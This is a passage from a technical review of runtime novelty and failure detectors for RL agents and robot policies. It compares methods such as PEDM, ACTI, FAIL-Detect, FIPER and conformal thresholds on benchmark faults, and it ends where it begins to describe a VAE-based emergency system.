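DEXTER needs several steps of evidence, so it reacts more slowly than PEDM to a severe disturbance. It also has a separate forest for each reading, and none of its features would change if engine speed and road speed each kept their usual pattern over time but the relation between them changed. Nasvytis and colleagues leave features that span several readings to future work. They suggest running DEXTER and PEDM together, which makes sense because the two fail in different ways.

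### A threshold that needs no tuning

Most of these detectors need someone to choose a threshold or a slack. Zollicoffer and colleagues object that choosing well requires some idea of how large the anomalies will be, which designers lack when the danger is unforeseen. Their detector derives its threshold from the agent's world model, a dynamics model that predicts rich observations such as camera images.

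Zollicoffer and colleagues mainly use a world model called DreamerV2. At each step, the model uses a summary of the past, h_t, and the current image, x_t, to compute a probability distribution over a compact code, z_t, that describes the current situation. It can also predict a distribution over z_t from h_t alone. The difference between the two distributions shows how much the image departed from that prediction. They measure it with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

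To get a threshold, they run the model twice more with an empty history, h₀, once with the image and once without it. They treat a situation as ordinary as long as

An agent with a learned world model can check for new situations by testing whether KL[p(z_t | h_t, x_t) ‖ p(z_t | h_t)] ≤ KL[p(z_t | h_t, x_t) ‖ p(z_t | h₀)] − KL[p(z_t | h_t, x_t) ‖ p(z_t | h₀, x_t)]. Here x_t is the current observation, z_t is the model's latent state, h_t is its summary of the history, and h₀ is an empty history. The left side measures how far the model's prediction from history alone is from its estimate after seeing the observation. The right side measures how much closer the observation brings a prediction made without history to that same estimate. If the left side is larger, the agent can treat this as a sign that the situation may be new.

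The left side is the surprise. The right side is the threshold, which is how much the image improves the prediction when the model has no history. Suppose that in an ordinary street the surprise is 2, and the prediction is off by 30 with neither history nor image and by 8 with the image alone. The threshold is then 22, so there is no alarm. In a strange street the model predicts badly from the history, so the surprise might rise to 25. The image also helps less, because the model cannot interpret it well, so the error with the image alone might rise to 18 and the threshold fall to 12. The surprise is now above the threshold, which triggers the alarm. If a strange image makes the prediction worse than no image at all, the threshold is negative and the alarm is certain.

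Early in training the inequality fails, so the agent treats everything as new. The inequality starts to hold as the model learns its environment, but it is not guaranteed to always hold, because KL divergence is not a true distance. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can fail even when nothing is new.

They tested the method in a grid world with a door and a key, in four Atari video games and on four simulated machines that the agent observed through images. In each, they trained an agent, froze it and then changed something. They compared the method with RIQN, an older detector that predicts observations with an ensemble and adds up the errors with CUSUM. They tuned RIQN's settings for each environment. The table gives some of the results, with the delay counted in steps from when the change could first be noticed.

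| Change | Delay, KL method | AUROC, KL method | Delay, RIQN | AUROC, RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars become invisible | 0.01 or less | 0.99 or more | 2.87 | 0.938 |
| Kangaroo: character switches floors | 9.9 | 0.787 | 166.3 | 0.541 |
| Boxing: one arm stops working | 52.6 | 0.708 | 347.5 | 0.505 |
| Grid world: lava near the goal | 0.11 | 0.732 | 0.01 or less | 0.760 |
| Walker: much higher friction | 5.93 | 0.99 or more | 13.6 | 0.722 |
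| Cart and pole: heavier pole | 51.9 | 0.799 | 6.20 | 0.915 |
| Four-legged robot: strongly damped joints | 112.9 | 0.507 | 103.0 | 0.489 |

The KL method's false-alarm rate was at most 1% in every environment. RIQN's averaged about 31% in the Atari games and 28% on the simulated machines, and reached 68% on the cart and pole, which makes its short delay there much less impressive. Even a rate of 1% would be high if it applies to single steps, since a robot that takes ten steps per second could raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. The KL method also ran several hundred times faster than RIQN.

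The method worked best when the change was easy to see. When the physics changed, its performance ranged from almost perfect detection of high friction to chance level for damped joints. A car that drives onto clear ice faces a change in physics that is hard to see.

A further experiment shows that a detector measures novelty relative to the agent's experience, not to everything in its world. The grid-world agent had learned to walk from left to right through a door, so it had hardly ever seen the door from behind. Zollicoffer and colleagues then disabled the goal, the only change they wanted the detector to find. But the detector often raised alarms at the unfamiliar view of the door, and its accuracy was 0.49. When they trained the agent from both sides of the door, accuracy rose to 0.91.

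The experiment counted those extra alarms as errors, but they were not unreasonable, since the policy had little practice on that side of the door either. Still, an unfamiliar view of a door is harmless, and a novelty score does not distinguish new dangers from new opportunities. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) stress in *Can you trust your Agent?* that an unknown situation does not necessarily lead to a harmful decision.

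### The same score as a reward

Researchers who study novelty in reinforcement learning often train agents to seek it. When rewards are rare, an agent may never find one by acting at random, so researchers give it a bonus for reaching new states. At each step it receives r_t = e_t + i_t, where e_t is the ordinary reward and i_t is the bonus.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a well-known bonus for visiting new states. The method trains a network f̂ to reproduce the outputs of a second network, f, whose random weights stay fixed, on the states the agent visits. For a state x, the bonus is the remaining error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖², which is small for familiar states and larger for new ones. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with many deadly obstacles and very few rewards, the best agent trained with this bonus often found 22 of the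 24 rooms on the first level.

The bonus often spiked when the character lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. Burda and colleagues let the agent count bonuses it would earn after a game ended, partly because an agent that lost all future bonuses by dying might become too averse to risk. This is sensible in a game that can restart, but on a real road the same bonus would reward a car for trying to drive on ice.

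Both the bonus and the alarm work less well when the score responds to something other than novelty. If the score is the error in predicting the next observation, a television showing random static can attract the agent forever, because the next picture is always unpredictable. An alarm based on the same score would keep going off falsely in front of the television. Random network distillation avoids this problem because the agent instead predicts the output of f, which is always the same for the same input.

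Random network distillation can also signal that a situation is new. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for infinitely wide networks, the method's expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble, up to a constant factor. Real networks are finite, so the result is an idealization, but it suggests that the method shares a weakness with ensemble disagreement. It detects inputs for which training data were scarce, so it can miss an icy road that looks normal in the image.

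During exploration, f̂ keeps learning and the bonus fades, which *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists as a serious drawback. When f̂ is used as an alarm, engineers should freeze it at the same time as the policy. Otherwise f̂ would adapt to any new situation that lasted long enough, and the alarm would stop even though the policy had not been trained for it.

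## How well do novelty detectors work on agents that act?

Researchers test novelty detectors by running a trained agent in a simulator and introducing a fault, such as sensor noise or stronger gravity, partway through the episode. The detector scores every step. A good detector gives higher scores during the fault than during ordinary operation, raises an alarm soon after the fault begins, and rarely raises false alarms.

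Suppose a detector gives scores of 2, 1, 4 and 3 to four ordinary steps, and 3.5, 5, 7 and 6 to the first four steps of a fault. There are 16 ways to pair a faulty step with an ordinary one, and the faulty step has the higher score in 15 of them. The AUROC is therefore 15/16, or about 0.94.

An alarm needs a threshold, whereas AUROC does not depend on one. The *false-positive rate* is the share of ordinary steps that trigger the alarm, and the *detection delay* is the number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm. With a threshold of 3.2, the alarm goes off as soon as the fault begins, but it also goes off on one of the four ordinary steps, a false-positive rate of 25%. A threshold of 4.5 gives no false alarms and a delay of one step. With a threshold of 8, the alarm never goes off, although the AUROC is still 0.94.

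*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) changed the physics of two simple balancing tasks and corrupted the images of the video game Pong. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) adapted several common simulated environments and introduced the detector RIQN. In 2023, Haider and colleagues added tests in which a simulated robot's body mass changed, its motors carried out commands incorrectly, or an outside force pushed it.

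### Comparing scores at the same moment

A detector's score can rise during an episode even when nothing goes wrong. Mittag and colleagues note that prediction errors tend to grow late in an episode, especially near its end or when the agent touches something. Suppose the score is about 1 while a moon lander descends and about 2 once its legs touch the ground. If a fault begins just before landing and has no effect on the score, the scores after the fault begins will still be higher than those before it. A test that compares the two periods would wrongly count this increase as a detection of the fault.

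*Matched-time evaluation* avoids this error. Researchers run each episode twice from the same random seed, once with the fault and once without it, and compare scores at the same step. For example, the detector succeeds at step 300 only if its score there is higher in the faulty run than in the ordinary run.

Matching times can lower a detector's score substantially. One detector in *OOD-RL-Bench* measures how quickly trajectories that start out similar move apart. Its average AUROC was 0.901 when the benchmark compared steps before and after the fault, but 0.539 with matched times, which is barely better than chance. In episodes without a fault, the same detector could tell late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.812. PEDM, the ensemble that compares predicted and observed next states, fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

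Drift can also make a detector look worse than it is, as it did with the density methods that scored below chance in tests by Haider and colleagues. Drift is a common problem. In later tests by Mittag and colleagues, eight of fifteen detectors distinguished late steps from early ones even in episodes without faults.

Matched times make a test fairer, but they do not help a deployed agent, which has no matching fault-free run to compare with its own. Its threshold must still account for the drift.

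### Nine faults in a moon lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* uses LunarLander, a simple simulation in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. The agent receives eight readings, which give the spacecraft's position, velocity, tilt and rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground. At each step it fires one of three engines or none. The benchmark fits eight detectors to 30 ordinary episodes and tests them on 20 episodes for each of nine faults. An episode lasts up to 500 steps and the fault begins at step 166, so the longest possible detection delay is 334 steps.

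Five of the faults alter the recorded readings after the episode ends. The other four act during the flight and can send the lander off course. For each fault, the table shows the detector with the highest matched-time AUROC, that detector's delay, and the shortest delay among all eight detectors. A delay of 334 means the detector never raised an alarm.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Its delay | Shortest delay |
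|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in every reading | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Readings drop to zero at random | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Some readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All readings shift and vary more | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Engines repeat an old command | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Every movement is larger | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 | 26.9 |
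| Movements grow gradually larger | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 | 81.3 |
| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 | 72.6 |
| Movements are larger only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 | 145.9 |

The detectors found corrupted readings almost perfectly, except for late ones, which a detector can spot only by comparing them with the agent's recent actions.

The main engine fault was the hardest to detect. It changes the lander's movement only while that engine fires, but once the fault begins, the benchmark labels every step as abnormal. Some of those steps contain little to detect, so this labeling may partly explain the low AUROC.

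PEDM had the highest average AUROC, 0.874, followed by the time-series detector, which summarizes the last few readings much as DEXTER does, at 0.839 and kernel density at 0.730. CUSUM averaged 0.495, no better than chance. It adds up small deviations, so it should suit the gradual fault, but it was not the best detector even for that fault.

Kernel density did best when the engines repeated an old command. It uses only the readings, so it responded to the lander drifting into states it seldom visits, not to the engine fault itself. It can therefore raise such an alarm only after the fault has begun to affect the lander.

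Small faults were much harder to detect than large ones. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when each movement was 15% larger than normal and 0.927 when movements were more than twice their normal size.

### Good scores, late alarms

Despite its high AUROC, PEDM was the slowest of the eight detectors. It took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm, out of a possible 334. At ten steps per second, that would be about 27 seconds, in which a car going 50 kilometers per hour would travel almost 380 meters.

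The cause is PEDM's threshold, which *OOD-RL-Bench* sets at the highest score at any step in a held-out set of ordinary episodes. During a fault, most of PEDM's scores were higher than the ordinary score at the same step, which is all that AUROC measures. But they often stayed below the threshold, so PEDM raised no alarm.

A lower threshold gives faster alarms but more false ones. In their later tests, Mittag and colleagues used a threshold that about 5% of ordinary steps exceed, which would produce about 25 false alarms in an ordinary episode of 500 steps. PEDM's average delay in those tests was 12.5 steps. The threshold explains only part of the difference, because those tests also used other environments and mostly easier faults.

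So many false alarms also make a detector look fast. A detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would raise one about 20 steps after a fault began, on average. Real false alarms tend to cluster, with long gaps between clusters, so they coincide with a new fault less often. Even so, a delay of 12.5 steps is less impressive than it first appears. The same caution applies to the shortest delays in the table. CUSUM was fastest to raise an alarm for the main-engine fault, but its AUROC there was 0.470, so it was probably not responding to the fault.

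One fair way to compare detectors is to lower each one's threshold until it catches 95% of faulty steps, then count the false alarms. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, PEDM did best on this measure but still raised false alarms on about 38% of ordinary steps. For late readings the share was 85%, close to the 95% expected from random guessing.

A high AUROC is therefore a poor reason to choose one detector over another. When every movement was larger, the time-series detector had a slightly lower AUROC than PEDM (0.899 against 0.927), but it raised the alarm after 27 steps, while PEDM took 297.

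### Predicting forward and backward

A single threshold must be high enough for the least predictable moments of a task, so it is too high for the rest. Mittag and colleagues introduced a detector in 2026, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* (ACTI), that addresses this by comparing each step with the same step in ordinary episodes. ACTI also uses two models, whereas PEDM needs only predictions of the next state.

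The forward model, q_f, estimates how likely the next state is, given the current state and action. The backward model, q_r, estimates how likely the current state is, given the next state and the same action. ACTI computes the difference

i_t = log q_f(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) − log q_r(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t).

The idea was that some ordinary transitions, such as a leg hitting the ground, are hard to predict in either direction. That difficulty would largely cancel out in the difference, leaving a better sign of a fault.

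ACTI next measures how unusual the difference is for that point in the episode:

z_t = |i_t − μ(t)| / σ(t),

where μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of the difference at step t of ordinary episodes. If the difference at step 300 is usually about 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 4 gives a z of 4. The final score is the average of the last 20 values of z.

Mittag and colleagues compared fifteen detectors in six environments: LunarLander, a two-part pendulum, three simulated walking or running robots and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. They trained ten policies for each environment. To avoid favoring any detector, they chose five severity levels for each of nine faults before running the detectors, based on how much the fault changed the agent's trajectory or readings. Only four faults passed this screening in all six environments, and the main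 comparison uses those four: noisy readings, readings that drop to zero, shifted readings and stuck actuators.

ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. The gap was largest for the mildest faults, where ACTI scored 0.923 and PEDM scored 0.827. With thresholds set to catch 95% of faulty steps, ACTI raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary steps and PEDM on 22%. ACTI was also about 127 times faster to compute, though PEDM can still score several thousand transitions per second, which is enough for many robots. The two methods' detection delays did not differ significantly.

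But the backward model, which gave the method its name, had no demonstrated benefit. Mittag and colleagues built a version called ACTI-Forward that uses only the forward model, with the same calibration and averaging. Its AUROC was 0.002 higher than the full method's, a difference that could easily be chance, and it raised alarms 2.2 steps sooner. They recommend ACTI-Forward and suggest that comparing each step with its ordinary profile may already remove the difficulty that the backward model was meant to cancel.

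Most of the measured improvement came from simpler parts of the method:

- At the middle level of severity, averaging over 20 steps raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969, but it lengthened the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.
- Calibrating each step separately, instead of using one profile for the whole episode, added 0.009 to the AUROC and shortened the delay by 16 steps.
- Telling the models which action the agent took added 0.010 and saved 6 steps.

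In an early trial with one policy per environment and no matched times, the benefit of knowing the action appeared to be 0.09, about nine times as large.

PEDM's score uses neither the averaging nor the step-by-step calibration, so adding them might narrow its gap to ACTI. The calibration also depends on step 300 of one episode resembling step 300 of another. That holds for a lander that always starts at the top of the screen, but a delivery car could be anywhere after 300 steps. Its designers would need another way to tell which part of the task it was in.

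The main comparison contains mostly easy faults, so an average of 0.958 is weak evidence of how well a detector handles hard ones. Results were mixed where Mittag and colleagues could test late readings and action-dependent faults. With late readings in LunarLander, ACTI scored about 0.68 and PEDM 0.733. A version of ACTI that ignored actions scored only 0.517, which fits the explanation that late readings look wrong only when compared with the agent's actions. For action-dependent faults, ACTI scored 0.894 in Breakout and PEDM 0.600, but no detector exceeded 0.65 on the pendulum.

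### Two statistics instead of 794

*DEEDEE* (2025) asks how little information a detector needs. The DEEDEE detector keeps DEXTER's ten-step window and isolation forests but replaces its 794 features with two. One is the mean of the ten values. The other is a similarity,

k = s · exp(−d/σ²),

where d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and the nine before it, and s and σ are constants that set the scale.

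Suppose a speed reading is normally steady at 10. If a fault makes it alternate between 9 and 11, the mean of the ten values is still 10, but d rises from 0 to 20 and the similarity falls. If the speed instead settles at 12, d soon returns to 0 while the mean stays at 12. Together, the two features can respond to a change in a signal's level or shape.

*DEEDEE* compares its two-feature detector with PEDM and DEXTER on 24 tests of the kind Nasvytis and colleagues designed, in which the noise follows a pattern over time. The detector had a higher AUROC than PEDM in 23 tests and a higher AUROC than DEXTER in 16, with one tie with DEXTER. It took about 2 seconds to train, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

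DEEDEE does not use the agent's actions, and it did much worse than PEDM when a robot arm severely distorted the commands it received. On three such faults, PEDM scored between 0.95 and 0.99, and DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72.

These tests compare steps before and after the fault in the same episode, so drift may have affected the scores. *DEEDEE* also covers ten pairs of mild and severe faults in two robot-arm tasks, and the results make this likely. Most of the mild faults change some quantity by only about 1%, yet in all ten pairs the detector scored at least as high on the mild fault as on the severe one. A detector that responds to the fault itself should do better as the fault grows, as PEDM did in the lander with matched times.

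The evidence is better for the general idea that simple statistics can be enough. Mittag and colleagues tested a detector that uses only means, spreads and the differences between successive readings, though they did not test DEEDEE itself. With matched times, the simple detector's AUROC was 0.898, almost the same as DEXTER's 0.905.

### What the tests leave out

The results of these tests depend on which faults the researchers choose. Mittag and colleagues excluded a fault from an environment if they could not scale its effect reliably, which removed late readings and action-dependent faults from four of the six environments. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it also makes the set of faults easier than what an agent might meet. All the environments are simulated, and none of the nine faults puts a new object in the agent's way or changes only its goal. Designers can also tune new detectors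 to a public list of faults, so Mittag and colleagues recommend testing on kinds of fault that the designers have not seen.

A high AUROC also doesn't show that a detector recognizes danger. In one balancing task, Haider and colleagues found that PEDM detected severe faults with an AUROC of 0.96, although those faults reduced the policy's reward by only 2%. Five of the nine faults in *OOD-RL-Bench* were edited into recordings of a lander that was flying normally. Detecting one of these counts as much toward a detector's score as detecting a fault that makes the lander crash.

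Finally, the detectors in *OOD-RL-Bench* score each episode after it has ended, so their alarms cannot affect what the agent does, and the results cannot show whether a warning would have come in time. A delay of 27 steps might be harmless while the lander is high above the ground but lead to a crash just before it touches down. To test whether warnings come early enough, researchers would have to let the alarm switch the agent to a *fallback policy*, a simple behavior that they assume to be safe, and count the crashes with and without the switch, including any caused by false alarms.

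## Can a robot recognize failure after seeing only successes?

Detecting novelty is not the same as detecting failure. A novelty detector would raise a false alarm when a table-clearing robot does its job perfectly on a tablecloth it has never seen. It could also miss a real failure, such as the robot dropping a glass on a tablecloth it has seen many times.

In experiments, robots commonly fail in familiar situations and succeed in unfamiliar ones. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a simulated robot that assembled a frame from several parts failed in 23% of 1,000 runs, although nothing about the scene was new. In the doctoral thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a policy for closing boxes succeeded in 41% of runs with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Three detectors that compared each observation with familiar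 ones raised an alarm in every one of those successful runs.

Recorded failures would help train a failure detector, but they are scarce, so several research groups have tried training detectors on successful runs alone.

### Scores from successful runs

Xu and colleagues' method, FAIL-Detect, first reduces what the robot observes, and in some versions also what it plans to do, to one score at each moment. They compared nine scores. The most consistent one, logpZO, uses a network f that learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise. In training, each observation O gets a random partner Z from a standard normal distribution, and f learns the direction Z − O at points along the straight line between them. To score a new observation, the detector takes one step in the direction that f gives:

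Ẑ = O + f(O, 0), with the score ‖Ẑ‖².

A familiar observation should be mapped to a region where such noise is common. Training does not determine where an unfamiliar observation is mapped, so it may end up far from the center and get a high score.

The second stage sets a threshold for each moment of the task. Engineers collect new successful runs of the finished policy and split them into two groups. The first group gives the average score μ_t at each moment t. For each run in the second group, they find the largest amount by which its score rose above that average, measured in units of a scale s_t. They then choose a width h that about 95% of these runs stay within, and the threshold is

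η_t = μ_t + h·s_t.

Like ACTI, the method compares each moment with the same moment in ordinary runs, so the threshold can be lower in the more predictable parts of a task.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, such as putting a square nut on a rod, and on two tasks with a real two-armed robot, which folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. They also changed the conditions, for instance by moving the simulated camera 10 centimeters during a run or giving the real robot a green towel after training with white and gray ones. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successes that don't, so guessing gives 50%. With the best score for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. An engineer who had to choose one score in advance should expect somewhat lower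 accuracy.

On average, the fastest alarms came before a successful run would have ended, which is early enough to save time but not always to prevent the failure. In the nut task, the score jumped when the nut slipped out of the gripper, and in a task where two arms passed a hammer between them, it jumped when the hammer fell.

The green towel revealed a more serious weakness in the detectors. One policy still cleaned up the spill with it in 38 of 50 runs. But when the real robot started under unfamiliar conditions, most detectors were less accurate with thresholds set from ordinary runs, and some raised alarms in nearly all successful runs. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so the high scores were partly justified. New thresholds based on successes under the changed conditions worked better, but an agent in an unforeseen situation has no such successes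 to use.

### Watching what the robot plans

A detector can also examine how the policy responds to a strange scene. Agia's system, Sentinel, does this in two ways. Many robot policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first part and plan again. If a policy plans sixteen movements and carries out eight, the second half of one plan covers the same period as the first half of the next. Sentinel's first component, STAC, draws many possible plans each time the policy plans and measures how much they differ from the previous set over the shared period. It adds up these differences during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set using successful runs. A robot that keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right builds up a high total.

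STAC handled the unfamiliar boxes better than the detectors that looked only at observations. It raised no alarm in 93% of the successful runs and caught 99% of the failures. But a robot can stall or put an object in the wrong place while its plans remain consistent. Sentinel therefore also uses a *vision-language model*, a large network that answers written questions about images. The model receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task and the time limit, and assesses whether the robot is still making progress. In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, STAC alone caught 44% of them. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93%, but also raised the false alarm rate by seven percentage points. In 20 runs with a real robot that pushed a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in the ten successes.

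The vision-language model took 14 seconds to respond on average, which is too long if the robot is about to drop something. Using this model also makes Sentinel an imperfect example of learning from successes alone. The robot's data contained no failures, but the model's training data almost certainly included many pictures and descriptions of things going wrong.

STAC can be slow too. When Xu and colleagues tested it without the vision-language model, its average alarm in the nut task came after 352 steps, while a successful run took only 151. With a threshold that varied over time, the average fell to 119. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that the delay arises because a sum over the whole run keeps growing, so it can flag failed runs mainly by their greater length.

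The failure predictor FIPER adds up scores only over a recent window. It raises an alarm if the observations are unfamiliar and the planned actions are uncertain. It measures unfamiliarity with random network distillation, the novelty score described earlier. To measure uncertainty, it sorts many sampled actions into bins and computes their entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of actions in each bin.

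Entropy can distinguish a choice between clear options from confusion, even when variance ranks the clear choice as more uncertain. When a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, half of its sampled actions might be −1 and half +1, which gives a variance of 1 and an entropy of 1 bit. If the robot is confused and eight sampled actions are spread evenly from −1 to +1, each in its own bin, the variance is only 0.43 but the entropy is 3 bits.

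FIPER averaged 78% balanced accuracy across three simulated and two real tasks, compared with 69% for logpZO and 68% for STAC. The table shows how much FIPER's performance depends on the alarm rule. A "band" is a threshold like FAIL-Detect's, which most successful runs stay under from start to finish. The alternative sets the threshold separately at each moment, using a quantile of the successful runs' scores at that moment. Alarm times are given as fractions of the maximum run length.

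| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes without alarm | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | Band | 72% | 84% | 0.47 |
| Both scores high | Separate for each moment | 91% | 65% | 0.30 |
| Either score high | Band | 98% | 18% | 0.08 |
| Either score high | Separate for each moment | 100% | 5% | 0.02 |

FIPER's main results use the second row, but its mathematical guarantee against false alarms covers the band, not the separate thresholds. Even the band gave false alarms in 16% of successful runs, more than the 1% to 10% the researchers had allowed. One likely reason is that the tests included unfamiliar conditions, which the guarantee does not cover.

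Requiring both scores to be high can also miss failures in which the policy is confidently wrong in an unfamiliar scene. A car that has learned to drive to the end of every street, for example, will pass the right house with consistent plans and little uncertainty. STAC and FIPER would probably both miss this error, though a vision-language model given the address might detect it.

The distinction between novelty and failure matters even more for large policies that can handle many new scenes. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of such a policy on the same data in different orders and measured how much their planned actions differed. The resulting detector raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% for logpZO and 54% for random network distillation. Its balanced accuracy was 72%,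 which is eight points above the best alternative but still far too low to rely on the detector alone.

### A surgical robot

The best results come from *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026). Their detector learns from successful demonstrations how the camera view normally changes over a few steps, given the recent images and the robot's commands. It then scores how poorly the actual view fits this learned pattern.

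Huang and colleagues tested it on four tasks. A simulated robot picked up a needle and put a ring over a post, and a real one pulled back artificial tissue and inserted a shunt, a small tube. The test set contained 320 failed and 80 successful runs. There were twenty kinds of failure, including dropped needles, blood on the lens and a frozen camera.

Using images from the robot's wrist camera, the detector caught 306 of the 320 failures (95.6%) and raised false alarms in 2 of the 80 successes (2.5%). At the same false-alarm rate, logpZO caught 61.9% of failures. When Huang and colleagues retrained the model from different random starting points, the average over four versions was slightly worse, with 93.4% of failures caught and a false-alarm rate of 4.7%. The alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after a failure began, but it took only 0.07 seconds for blood on the lens and 3.4 seconds for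 a needle in an unusual starting position.

The detector's performance depended heavily on the camera's position, and even more on the choice of score. With a fixed camera that viewed the whole workspace, the detector caught only 46.2% of the failures. With the wrist camera, it caught 4.1% when Huang and colleagues used the same model's uncertainty about the next view as the score. Like ensemble disagreement, this uncertainty can be low even when what happens differs from the model's prediction.

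### Nineteen successful runs

Huang and colleagues set their threshold by *conformal prediction*. For each task, they recorded 19 successful runs that they had not used for training and noted the highest score in each. If a 20th successful run comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. If the threshold is the largest of the 19 recorded scores, a new successful run therefore has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm.

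In general, with N successful runs and an allowed false-alarm rate α, engineers sort the N highest scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 19 runs and a rate of 5%, this is 20 × 0.95 = 19, the last position. For 18 runs, 19 × 0.95 is 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 scores. A new run would exceed all 18 with a probability of 1/19, or 5.3%, so no finite threshold is guaranteed to keep the rate at 5%. A rate of 1% requires at least 99 runs.

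The method works for any score, even one from a poor network, and the 5% applies to a whole run rather than a single step. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a detector that also learns from successes, uses an ordinary quantile without the N + 1 correction, so it treats its error rate as approximate.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 19 runs that engineers might have recorded. All 19 may have unusually low scores by chance. The probability that they all fall in the lowest 90% of successful runs' scores is 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%, and in those cases the true false-alarm rate is above 10%. The engineers cannot tell from the 19 runs alone whether theirs is such a case.

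The argument depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that every order of the old and new runs is equally probable, so future successes must resemble past ones. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in the surroundings or in how operators behave can break this assumption. The green towel also broke it, because successful runs with it had higher scores than successful runs with familiar towels.

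Engineers can include more kinds of runs. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with extra objects in the scene and reworded instructions, which made failure detection more reliable under changed conditions. But their detector learns from labeled failures as well as successes, and engineers have to think of the changes in advance.

### The failures it misses

The guarantee limits false alarms in successful runs but not missed failures, so a detector that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. In the surgical tests, all the detectors with adjustable thresholds used the same 19 runs per task and the same 5% rate, but the share of failures they caught ranged from 1.6% to 95.6%.

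The guarantee also doesn't cover how often an alarm is correct, which depends on how common failures are. If a robot fails in 10 of 1,000 runs, a detector with the surgical study's rates would catch 9 or 10 of those failures and raise about 25 false alarms, so nearly three out of four alarms would be false.

Agia notes that a guarantee of detecting failures would require data from failed runs as well as successful ones. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, show how such a guarantee works for systems that warn of danger. The calculation mirrors the one with 19 successes. If engineers have 19 recorded dangers and set the threshold at the lowest of their danger scores, a new danger from the same source has at most a 5% chance of scoring lower and going unnoticed. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal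 Prediction* (2025) used 25 unsafe simulated quadcopter flights to limit missed dangers, and adding safe flights reduced false alarms.

An agent with no experience of danger cannot use this method. Collecting some failures would only partly help, because new dangers would also have to be exchangeable with the recorded ones. With nineteen recorded skids, the method could limit how often a car fails to detect similar skids, but not how often it fails to detect a mattress in the road.

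An agent that has seen only successes can have a failure detector with a known false-alarm rate under ordinary conditions, and tests can show that the detector catches many kinds of failure it was not trained on. The surgical study provides good evidence of this, since its detector had no failures to learn from. But the absence of an alarm does not show that a new situation is safe, and test results may be too optimistic if researchers stage most of the failures. Huang and colleagues' detector missed only 3 of the 230 failures they staged, but 11 of the 90 that the robot's policy produced by itself. In seven of those 11, the robot had failed to line up the ring with the post.

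## Can an agent improvise an escape from a danger it has never met?

When an alarm goes off, an agent without a suitable policy or an accurate model can still act, see what happens and adjust. In 2021, Maguire and colleagues built a complete emergency system on this idea. It treats reconstruction error as a sign of danger, then searches for actions that keep the error from growing. In a driving simulator, it avoided about 70% of collisions with obstacles that the car had never encountered, but they did not compare it with a car that simply braked as hard as it could.

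The system assumes that familiar states are relatively safe. Maguire and colleagues give the example of a drone that flies too low and becomes hard to control because of disturbed air near the ground. Climbing returns it to conditions that are more familiar and easier to fly in.

### An alarm that looks ahead

The detector uses a *variational autoencoder* (VAE), whose encoder outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution instead of a single code. The decoder rebuilds the image from a code picked at random from this distribution. Maguire and colleagues trained the VAE on 72,000 small images from one hour of simulated driving, recorded at 20 images per second on streets without obstacles.

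By the time the error crosses a threshold, the car may be too close to the obstacle. The detector therefore fits a quadratic curve to the last 15 errors and extends it seven steps into the future. It raises the alarm if the last three predicted errors are all above the threshold.

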